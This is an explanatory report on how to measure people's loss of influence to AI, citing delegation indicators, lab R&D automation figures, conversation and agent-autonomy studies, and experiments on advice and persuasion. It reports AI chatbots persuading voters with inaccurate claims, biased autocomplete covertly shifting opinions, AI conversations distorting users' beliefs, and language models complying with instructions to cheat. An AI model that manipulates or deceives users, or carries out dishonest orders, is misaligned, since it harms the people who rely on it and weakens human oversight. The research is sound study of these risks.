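Averaging can also hide a loss. If AI gave people more choice as consumers while they lost influence over government, an arithmetic mean could stay level for decades.

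A single index of individuals' share of power is only as meaningful as its weights and formula, so researchers who publish one should also publish every component and the results under other reasonable formulas. Some conclusions do not depend on these choices. For example, if individuals' influence fell on every dimension, any index that rises with each of its components would fall, whether it added or multiplied them.

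## Records of how far institutions now decide through AI

Surveys and expert ratings may show a loss of influence only long after it happens. Records of what institutions hand over to AI could give an earlier warning. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and workers can strike. If AI does their work, people lose the bargaining power that came from being needed, even though they can still vote.

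Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so have less reason to answer to their citizens. Budget records already partly show how much governments depend on their citizens for revenue. Kuwait's government gets about nine-tenths of its revenue from oil, while the US federal government got about 84 percent of its revenue in 2024 from individual income taxes and payroll taxes. The American figure should fall if taxes on AI companies' profits replace taxes on wages. It is an imperfect indicator because individual income tax also covers dividends and capital gains, so owners could pay more of it as workers paid less.

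Kulveit and colleagues also propose indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and the state. Few of these indicators are measured regularly, but some records measure something close to them.

| Area | Proposed indicators | Closest existing records |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, unsupervised spending by AI | Surveys of managers, AI developers' reports on their own work |
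| Culture | AI's share of widely consumed content, relationships between people and AI | Estimates of AI-written text, samples of chatbot conversations |
| State | Complexity of laws, AI's role in courts, policy and security | Government lists of AI systems |

The online dashboard *Tracking AI Influence* is meant to gather such indicators in one place. *Metrics to Track Human Influence*, a web page on gaps in research, lists only two resources on the subject: the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, and the Anthropic Economic Index, in which Anthropic reports how people use its own AI product.

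### Does delegation mean losing control?

The main objection to these indicators is that people can delegate a decision without losing control of it. A minister who lets officials process passports still sets the rules and can change them if the results are bad. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) likewise do not count deference to AI as disempowering in itself. They note that a traveler who forgets how to steer by the stars after getting satellite navigation has not lost any power.

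Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI systems may work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise them. Companies that insist on close supervision would then lose business to companies that don't. This prediction could be wrong for decisions that people can check easily.

The objection also concerns only the person who delegates. Suppose a police chief replaces officers with surveillance software that obeys every order. The chief has more control than before, but nobody is left who might refuse an unlawful order. The objection is strong against the claim that AI systems will take power from everyone, but much weaker against the claim that most people will lose power to those who run institutions. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helpful assistance from displacement as an open research question. Answering it requires knowing who can still reverse or block the decisions,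 as well as where AI is used.

### Four degrees of involvement

AI can draft, filter, recommend or decide. Suppose a city has 100 apartments to allocate and 1,000 applicants.

- If AI drafts, officers choose the tenants and the software writes the letters.
- If AI filters, it picks 200 applications for officers to read.
- If AI recommends, officers read every application along with the software's suggested answer.
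- If AI decides, its choice takes effect unless somebody steps in.

Whether software recommends or decides depends on what happens if nobody acts. If an application stays open until an officer acts, the software only recommends, but if the applicant automatically gets a refusal after 24 hours, the software decides, even if an officer had the right to stop the refusal.

The four degrees cannot simply be ranked by influence. Filtering can matter more than recommending, because 800 applicants lose their chance without any officer reading their applications. Drafting can also affect the substance of a decision because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, AI guides what people create when it suggests how to phrase it. A good record would therefore list each degree separately. For example, JPMorgan's tool for shareholder votes recommends if portfolio managers make the final choice, but it may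 also filter the information they see.

### Government inventories and registers

Since 2020, an executive order has required most US federal agencies to publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. The 2024 inventories listed more than 2,000 uses, and agencies classified 351 of these as affecting people's rights or safety. The Government Accountability Office found that the total at 11 agencies rose from 571 uses in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024.

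An inventory counts systems, so a tool that transcribes meetings counts the same as one that screens millions of benefit claims. Rules from 2025 add a category for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Counting only these systems comes closer to measuring power, since it leaves out most uses of AI for drafting. However, agencies apply the label themselves, and they have a reason to use it sparingly because it requires extra testing and monitoring. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish inventories, so the lists omit much of the security apparatus that worries Kulveit and colleagues most.

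Registers in Europe have similar gaps. The Dutch government's algorithm register passed 1,000 entries in 2025, but it includes simple rule-based programs as well as AI. Britain requires central government departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions or deals directly with the public. A parliamentary committee found only 33 records in the British register in January 2025. If departments file the missing records, the register will grow quickly even without new tools.

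### Platform moderation in the European Union

Since 2023, the European Union has required large online platforms to explain each decision to remove or restrict a user's content and to file the explanation in a public database. Each entry records whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partly or not at all automated.

Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs analyzed 156 million of these entries from social media platforms in late 2023. They found that software detected and decided most cases, although X, formerly Twitter, reported no automation. TikTok made more than 350 times as many moderation decisions per user as X did. Amaury Trujillo and colleagues compared the entries with the platforms' own transparency reports and found inconsistencies, especially in X's data. The platforms fill in the automation fields themselves, so a low figure may reflect how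 a company interprets the form.

Any overall share of automated decisions is hard to interpret because platforms differ greatly in how many decisions they report. Suppose one platform reports 90 million decisions, 95 percent of them automated, and another reports 10 million, 5 percent of them automated. The combined share is 86 percent. If the larger platform starts reporting a batch of similar posts as one decision and its count halves, the combined share falls to 79 percent, although neither platform has changed how it moderates.

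According to the European Commission, users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions by early 2026, and platforms had reversed about 30 percent of those. A reversal restores the post but not the audience it would have had while it was down, such as on the day of an election. The database also omits ordinary ranking, a form of filtering in which AI selects the few posts a user sees from the thousands available. Ranking probably affects public debate more than removals do.

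### Software that manages workers

Companies have no general duty to publish how they use AI to make decisions, so most evidence comes from surveys. For *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), Anna Milanez and colleagues at the OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. Ninety percent of the American managers said their firms used such software, compared with 79 percent of those in four European countries and 40 percent of those in Japan. Among managers whose firms used it, 28 percent were concerned that accountability for its decisions was unclear, and 27 percent that they could not easily follow its logic.

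These percentages cover software with and without AI, and they measure whether firms use it rather than how much they let it decide. A firm whose software suggests a shift schedule counts the same as one whose software dismisses drivers automatically. Managers also have a reason to describe the final decision as theirs. Researchers could check the managers' answers by asking workers at the same firms whether anyone had ever changed one of the software's decisions when they asked.

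### What AI developers report about themselves

AI developers publish more detailed figures on their own research than most companies publish on any decision. This research affects many people because it determines what later AI systems can do.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how they allocate computing power, and how well people oversee AI agents. It estimated that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model, estimated that about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. Six months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says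 AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), Google's chief executive had said that AI generated three-quarters of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval.

| Developer | What it counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI research and development work that Claude led | 26% |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes that needed a person to steer or contribute | about 88% |
| Google | New code that AI generated and engineers approved | 75% |

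Both Google figures can be right. If an engineer tells an AI system what to build, corrects it twice and approves the result, AI has generated nearly all the code, but a person has steered the change. The 75 percent figure measures drafting, while the 88 percent figure is closer to a measure of who decides. Either figure quoted alone could mislead readers about how automated the company is.

Anthropic's 26 percent doesn't mean it has automated more than Google DeepMind, where about 12 percent of code changes needed no person, because Anthropic counted research work, which includes choosing and interpreting experiments. Anthropic also used its own models to rate who led the work. A newer model might rate the same work differently, so a rise from 1 to 26 percent is convincing only if the same model rated both months or people checked samples from each.

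All these companies have an interest in the results. A high figure is advertising for Anthropic's product and supports chief executive Dario Amodei's case for slowing the development of the most advanced AI. Emphasizing human involvement in the reported figures may reassure regulators and the public. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own risk staff's, and to have them monitor key figures such as these.

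An outside check in November 2026 showed the limits of such access. Anthropic let METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, see confidential evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, which is still better than trusting Anthropic alone.

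METR estimated how much AI had changed the pace of progress rather than the share of work AI performed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. This estimate is closer to Dahl's *M* because it compares progress with and without AI's contribution, but it does not show who chose the direction of the research.

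OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how far the company decides through AI but does not measure it. The system it describes can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. The November installment tracks the use of agents, researchers' time, lines of code and the number of experiments, which can all rise while the same few people keep choosing the priorities.

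*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes a new way to track the automation of AI research. Its title refers to the US government's database of the tasks in each occupation. If every developer used the same definitions to report whether people or AI chose the research question, designed the experiment and interpreted the result, increases in automation would be easier to compare across companies.

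Even perfect figures would mainly show how power moves within Anthropic. When Claude takes over a research decision from an Anthropic employee, voters and customers have the same say as before. They lose influence only if the employee gave weight to their interests and Claude does not, or if employees can no longer change what the company does by threatening to quit.

### Delegation in conversations

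Individuals also delegate to AI. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that the person holds false beliefs, makes value judgments that do not reflect their own values, or acts against those values. In one of their examples, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them to put economic needs above wildlife, or draft a public comment that misstates their view.

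The researchers could rarely tell from transcripts what people truly value, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe ratings for delegated value judgments and delegated actions were rarer. The researchers calculate that 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

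The potential for disempowerment was at least moderate in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, 5 percent on society and culture, and under 1 percent on software development. The rate for society and culture matters more for power over society than the rate for relationships and lifestyle, since a person who lets AI write a message to a partner gives up none of that power.

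Actual harm was harder to detect. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and in 0.018 percent they had taken actions that did not reflect their values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote and then regretted it. The researchers think these rates are probably lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may not return to say so.

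They also compared the ratings with people's and found that over 95 percent were within one level. This is a weak test because there are only four levels, so a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level except where people had chosen "severe". The screening also missed about a tenth of the conversations with at least moderate potential or signs of risk such as dependence on AI.

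The evidence of a trend comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. In this sample, the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest subjects. Sharma and colleagues warn that the mix of people who give feedback may have changed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 500 are complaints about simple errors. If a better model reduces the complaints to 100, the disempowering share rises from 5 to about 8 percent, even though the number of disempowering conversations stays at 50.

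Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with at least moderate potential than to the average conversation. A company that judged its product by user satisfaction would therefore miss the problem, much as a survey may miss a loss of influence that people do not notice.

Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team published its rating instructions so that others can apply them to other chatbots, but only the companies that run those chatbots have access to the conversations.

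### Agents that act without approval

AI agents carry out a series of actions, such as editing files or sending emails, and users can choose whether to approve each one. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Users who knew more about the subject got more work out of Claude per instruction. This is consistent with the view that people can delegate more while staying in charge.

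An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They had moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in. An indicator based only on approvals would wrongly record this change as purely a loss of control.

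Companies that build Claude into their own software automate a larger share of their use than people who chat with it. For *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude to rate transcripts from November 2025 on measures including how much autonomy the user had given it. Anthropic found that people worked together with Claude in just over half of Claude.ai conversations, while automated use dominated in business traffic. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that nearly eight in ten business interactions were automated. This difference is relevant to the balance of power between organizations and individuals, but the measure treats automating invoices the same as automating dismissals.

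According to Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026), researchers from Stanford, Oxford and a third group found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of about 250,000 Claude conversations. A task such as a job application can be consequential for the person who delegates it without affecting many others. To measure steering power, researchers would have to distinguish a job seeker who uses AI to apply from an employer who uses it to reject 500 applicants.

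### Which news sources AI cites

AI systems that answer questions about the news select which outlets to cite. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, identified the owners of 9,761 online news outlets and used web traffic estimates to calculate how concentrated news ownership is in 77 countries. Carragher measured concentration with the HHI, as Akimitsu did for AI suppliers.

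Counting owners alone would be misleading. Britain has 215 identified owners and Türkiye has 26, but news traffic is more concentrated in Britain because the BBC receives 40 percent of the traffic there.

| Country | Identified owners | HHI | Equivalent number of equal owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 215 | 0.188 | 5.3 |
| Türkiye | 26 | 0.136 | 7.4 |

Carragher then compared each outlet's share of traffic with its share of citations by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Citations were more concentrated than traffic for all five. In the median country, the HHI for citations was 1.23 times the HHI for traffic with Grok and 2.08 times with Gemini. With outlets grouped by owner, which was possible in only 54 countries, the ratios were 1.11 for Grok and 1.79 for Gemini. Some of the extra concentration may be unavoidable,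 since an AI answer cites only a few sources.

Carragher considered a scenario in which all American search traffic passed through AI Overviews and readers followed the citations. In this extreme case, concentration of news ownership in the United States would rise by 33 percent, compared with 10 percent from the 2026 merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery, which owns CNN. In practice, readers click only about one AI citation in twenty. The data also come from a single period, so they cannot show whether traffic follows citations. But an AI summary can influence readers who never click, and traffic records would not capture that influence.

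Carragher also reports that AI systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets of similar size when users asked in a country's own language. Russia and China account for most of the difference. The state outlets received about as many citations as expected from their traffic, while the commercial ones received fewer. The evidence is weaker when countries are compared one at a time, because state outlets got more than their share of citations in seven countries and less in three, a split that chance could easily produce.

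### How much text does AI write?

Researchers can estimate how much of a large collection of text AI wrote without identifying any particular document. They compare how often certain words occur in text by people and in text by AI, then find the mixture that best fits the collection. If *h* is a word's rate in human text, *m* its rate in AI text and *x* its rate in the collection, AI's share is

α = (*x* − *h*) / (*m* − *h*)

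For example, if a word appears in 1 of every 1,000 press releases written by people, 20 of every 1,000 written by AI and 5.75 of every 1,000 in the collection, then α is (5.75 − 1)/(20 − 1), or 25 percent. In practice, researchers use many words together.

Weixin Liang and colleagues used this approach in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) to estimate that by late 2024, AI had written or substantially modified about 18 percent of the text in consumer complaints about financial companies, 24 percent in corporate press releases and 14 percent in United Nations press releases. Both individuals and organizations were thus using AI to write. These estimates are two years old, and the method becomes less reliable as models change their style and people pick up words from AI.

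AI's share of published text can differ greatly from its share of the text people read. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI generated about half of new articles on the web, but only 14 percent of the articles that appeared in Google's search results. The second figure is closer to the measure Kulveit and colleagues ask for, which is AI's share of widely consumed content. Neither figure shows who chose the message, so they don't separate a press officer who tells AI exactly what to announce and delegates only the wording from an editor who asks AI what to write about.

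### Weighting decisions by stakes and reversibility

Most of these records give every decision or system the same weight. In a hypothetical city, software decides 9,000 parking fines a year, while officials decide 990 claims for housing benefit and 10 orders to demolish unsafe homes.

| Decision | Number | Cost of an error | Part of the cost that an appeal cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking fine | 9,000 | $50 | 10% |
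| Housing benefit | 990 | $5,000 | 40% |
| Demolition | 10 | $300,000 | 100% |

A weighted share of decisions by AI is

*W* = Σ *s* *u* *a* / Σ *s* *u*

where the sum covers all decisions, *s* is the cost of an error, *u* is the part that an appeal cannot undo, and *a* is 1 if AI decides and 0 if a person does. Suppose the city then lets the software decide the ten demolitions too.

| Method | AI's share before | AI's share after |
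|---|---|---|
| Simple count | 90% | 90.1% |
| Weighted by cost | 5% | 41% |
| Weighted by cost and reversibility | 1% | 61% |

The simple count makes the city look almost fully automated at the start and barely reflects the most important change. The weighted figures show that change clearly, but they depend on the weights. Money is a poor measure of what a family loses with its home, and an official who wanted a low score could assign a low value to that loss. Agencies should therefore publish the number of decisions of each type as well as the total, so that others can apply different weights. They should also report drafting, filtering and recommending separately, since any fixed value of *a* between 0 and 1 for these would be a guess.

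Reversibility is easier to record than stakes for some decisions. In its study of agents' autonomy, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take about eight that nobody could undo. Reversal also takes time and effort, and an action that could be reversed may stand because nobody notices it. The share of errors that people corrected, and how long the corrections took, would be a better basis for *u*.

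Small decisions can also add up to a large one. If the city's software wrongly fines every driver who parks outside a hospital, each error costs $50, but a single setting caused them all. Similarly, removing every post about a strike could decide its outcome, even though removing any one of them would hardly matter. Records should therefore list the choice of a model, and each change to its instructions, as a separate decision, with the combined stakes of all the cases it affects and the name of whoever made it.

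## Controlled experiments on AI advice and delegation

An official who signs a decision may have shaped it or simply accepted an AI system's recommendation. Researchers can find out which by assigning the recommendations at random and measuring how much the final decisions change with them.

### A measure of effective influence

Suppose a benefits officer decides 100 applications with advice from an AI system. The officer would approve 25 of them and refuse 15 whatever the system advised. In the other 60, reversing the advice would reverse the decision. The officer signs all 100 decisions but makes only 40 independently of the advice, so the officer has less influence over the decisions than their formal authority implies.

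Nobody can watch the same officer decide the same case for the first time twice. An experimenter therefore picks the advice for each case by coin toss and compares averages. The effective influence of the advice is

*E* = *P*(approve, if advised to approve) − *P*(approve, if advised to refuse)

In the example, *E* is 0.85 − 0.25, or 0.60. *E* is Dahl's *M* applied to advice. It is the smallest share of decisions that the advice could be changing, because any cases in which the officer did the opposite of what the system advised would cancel out some of the others.

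Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use information theory instead. They measure how much uncertainty about the outcome remains once the automation's actions are known, and credit that share to the human. They find that the human share is often low even when people perform major functions. With equal numbers of both kinds of advice, the benefits officer's share would be about 72 percent by this measure, compared with 40 percent in the simple count. An agency that reports such a figure should therefore say which formula it used.

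### Professionals who receive wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after correct advice | After wrong advice | Difference (points) |
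|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 57 |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% | 37 |

The last column is *E* for choosing the correct rating. Experience weakened the influence of the advice but did not remove it. Radiologists in a hospital would probably stop trusting a system that was wrong so often.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then revise their answers after seeing a language model's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent. Physicians who were wrong at first switched to the model's answer 64 percent of the time when it was correct, and those who were right at first switched 35 percent of the time when it was wrong. Both figures would have been 100 percent if the physicians had always deferred to the model,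 so they were using their judgment.

Physicians were more likely to abandon their own correct answer when they thought a source supported the model's wrong one. They did so in 15 of 23 such cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no such support, though they may also have been less sure of themselves in the first group. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations of the recommendations did not solve the problem.

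Other researchers report very little harm. In a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) counts 12 observations, or 0.2 percent, in which a pathologist did worse by adopting a wrong AI answer. But this rate depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI were wrong in only 1 percent of observations, for example, a rate of 0.2 percent would mean that pathologists did worse by adopting a fifth of its wrong answers.

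People also let errors stand because correcting them takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI system's labels and corrected fewer mistakes when correcting them took extra effort. An agency could therefore raise *E* by making officers write a page of reasons for every override.

### Officials and managers

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some decided alone, while others had advice from either a fair model that ignored gender and nationality or a discriminatory one that used both and strongly favored men. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model could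 lead them to discriminate, but these professionals followed it as often as others followed the fair model, so their review did not prevent its discrimination. The professionals did keep some discretion, since the fair model reduced their bias by gender but not by nationality.

*How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making* reports a hiring experiment with 538 public managers. The managers gave AI and human advice equal weight, according to the abstract on the research site IFP (2025), and may have preferred AI advice when reminded that discrimination is illegal.

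In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identified targets, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. Their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the general public's. Military training may explain this, but cadets also differ from the public in other ways.

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, had nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and less accurate, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate. Because the study covered only one company's shares, the more optimistic forecasts may have been less accurate by chance.

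Judges appear less easily swayed. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports the first randomized trial of risk scores in a court, which found that showing a judge the scores had little overall effect on pretrial decisions. Dyevre's review of the wider research, *Man and machine* (2026), finds at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

However, the trial compared cases with and without a score, and did not reverse any scores. It therefore shows how much the system has changed decisions so far, but not how much power someone would gain by altering it. A judge who agrees with most scores will decide much the same with or without them, but might still follow a wrong one.

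### Chatbots that persuade voters

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to chat with an AI model that argued for one of the two main candidates in a national election. More than 2,300 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report that a conversation raised support for the model's candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. By comparison, political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

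Opinions on policy move further. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. According to Vargiu and Nai, the most persuasive setup moved opinions by an estimated 16 points but also made more factual errors.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders who could win large cash prizes. Elite debaters moved opinions by 8 points and AI by about 14. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed, which suggests that the advantage came from the amount of information the AI provided. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. After 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 13 points to 2.

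Conversations with AI can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a short chat raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 13 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Most of the effect on behavior came from people who already agreed with the cause.

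These effects are large, but they were measured only in people who were paid to take part. Lin's participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). If a campaign held such conversations with a tenth of the electorate and gained two votes for every hundred people it reached, its vote share would rise by 0.2 points, which could decide a close election. Cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with rich campaigns, but it could also give power to AI developers, who choose which positions their models will argue for.

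### Writing assistants

Autocomplete can change opinions without any open attempt to persuade. In two experiments with 2,582 people, participants wrote about social issues with an assistant whose suggestions favored one side, and their views then moved toward that side, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who accepted none of the suggestions.

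Reading the same arguments as ordinary text had a weaker effect, and warning people about the bias did not help. A warning did work against a chatbot in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, which tested 2,144 Americans. ChatGPT persuaded people less after they had read that its training data favored the opposing party. People may find it easier to resist an argument than a suggested phrase, which they may not recognize as an argument.

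A neutral assistant would not entirely remove this influence because, as *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out, any assistant has to choose which examples and framings to offer. That choice is a small-scale form of the agenda control that RAND describes, and it matters most when the writer is drafting a law or a ruling.

### Delegation and dishonesty

Delegation can change what people ask for. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, which nobody else could check.

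| Who reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine that followed the participant's explicit rules | about 75% |
| A machine that learned from examples the participant chose | about 50% |
| A machine that the participant set between "accuracy" and "profit" | about 15% |

Vaguer instructions made it easier for people to ask for cheating without saying so. Similarly, an executive who tells an AI system to maximize profit may get a result they would not have explicitly ordered.

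The researchers also compared human and machine agents that received written instructions. When the instructions called for full cheating, many people refused, even though it lost them money. Three of the four language models complied 98 percent of the time and the fourth 79 percent. Attaching an explicit ban to each instruction reduced compliance most. The stakes were a few cents and the models are now old, so current systems may behave differently. But the result supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people who can refuse an order limit the power of whoever gives it.

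### AI that helps people take part

The Habermas Machine, an AI system from Google DeepMind, helps small groups find common ground. Four or five people write their opinions on a question, and the system drafts four possible group statements. The participants criticize a draft, and the system revises it. More than 56 percent of participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026).

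*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes how the researchers repeated the procedure with a representative sample of British people, who met online for three one-hour sessions in 2023. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that groups became less divided, and that minority views received more than proportional weight once participants had criticized the drafts. Dissenters therefore seem to have influenced the text. A direct test would reverse one participant's opinion before the system reads it and measure how much the group's statement changes.

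Critics such as Volpe object that a system built to maximize agreement can distort deliberation, which need not end in consensus. The statements were also not binding, so participants would have gained steering power only if a government or another institution had agreed to act on them. Taking part also requires time to read and write. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes saving that time with AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, but people would then need evidence that their representatives followed their wishes.

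AI can also help someone prepare for a decision that a professional will make. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot prepared patients for visits to specialists. The specialists' notes showed no detectable change in their decisions.

The outcome of help with claims is easier to measure. An agency that had refused benefits to 1,000 people could offer an AI assistant to 500 of them, chosen at random. If 60 of those 500 won an appeal, compared with 35 of the other 500, the offer raised the chance of reversing a refusal by 5 percentage points.

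### Influence and information

A high *E* does not always indicate a loss of control. If the AI system notices a pay slip that the benefits officer overlooked, the officer should change the decision. Researchers can allow for this by measuring responses to correct and wrong advice separately, as Chanda and colleagues did. They cannot do so for decisions with no correct answer, such as which of two families deserves an apartment more.

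Most of these experiments lasted minutes or hours, and participants faced neither a backlog of cases nor the risk of losing their jobs. Officers who use a system for years may learn its weaknesses or stop checking it. *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*, a trial registered in 2026, tests one step in that process by giving people helpful advice twice and misleading advice the third time.

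Results about what a model can do, such as how well it persuades, become outdated with each new model, but results about how people respond to advice may last longer. The suggestions shown to the radiologists did not come from a real AI system, so better models would change that finding only if they also changed how much people trust AI.

### Randomized audits inside an agency

Public agencies have allowed experiments on their own decisions. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) report an experiment with Peru's environmental enforcement agency in which analysts randomly received their case lists from managers or from an algorithm. The algorithm's lists lowered the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024) show how a court experiment that randomizes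 whether judges receive AI advice can compare the decisions of a judge alone, a judge with AI, and AI alone.

An agency could measure effective influence in three ways:

- **Delayed advice.** Officers decide a random sample of live cases before they see the recommendation, as in the test for shareholder votes. This misleads nobody, but it shows only the effect of having advice.
- **Test files.** The agency mixes closed or invented cases into the normal queue and reverses the advice in half of them. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to real X-rays.
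- **Close calls.** Where the system's score is near its cutoff, either recommendation is defensible, so the agency picks one at random. A second official checks the decision before it takes effect.

With 400 test files and an *E* of 60 points, the margin of error would be about 8 points. It would be wider if a few officers handled most of the files.

Giving deliberately wrong advice in a live case would be very hard to justify, because an applicant could lose their rent money. In many countries it would probably also breach the agency's duty to decide each case on its merits. Test files avoid this problem, but if they are drawn from closed cases, the agency would need a legal basis to reuse the personal data in them. Getting each applicant's consent to delayed advice would be difficult, but the agency can announce the audit and have an ethics board review it.

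European law gives agencies a reason to run such audits. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it also obliges providers to make overseers aware of the tendency to rely too much on AI. Gaudeul and colleagues warned professionals about discrimination, but awareness alone had little effect. Walter (2023) argues that institutions should rely on human overseers only where there is proof they prevent harm in the case at hand, and a randomized audit could supply that proof.

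Staff should know that test files exist, but not which ones they are. The agency should also publish *E* for each type of decision, but should not use it to discipline individual officers. If it did, officers could lower their scores by rejecting good advice at random, which would harm applicants.
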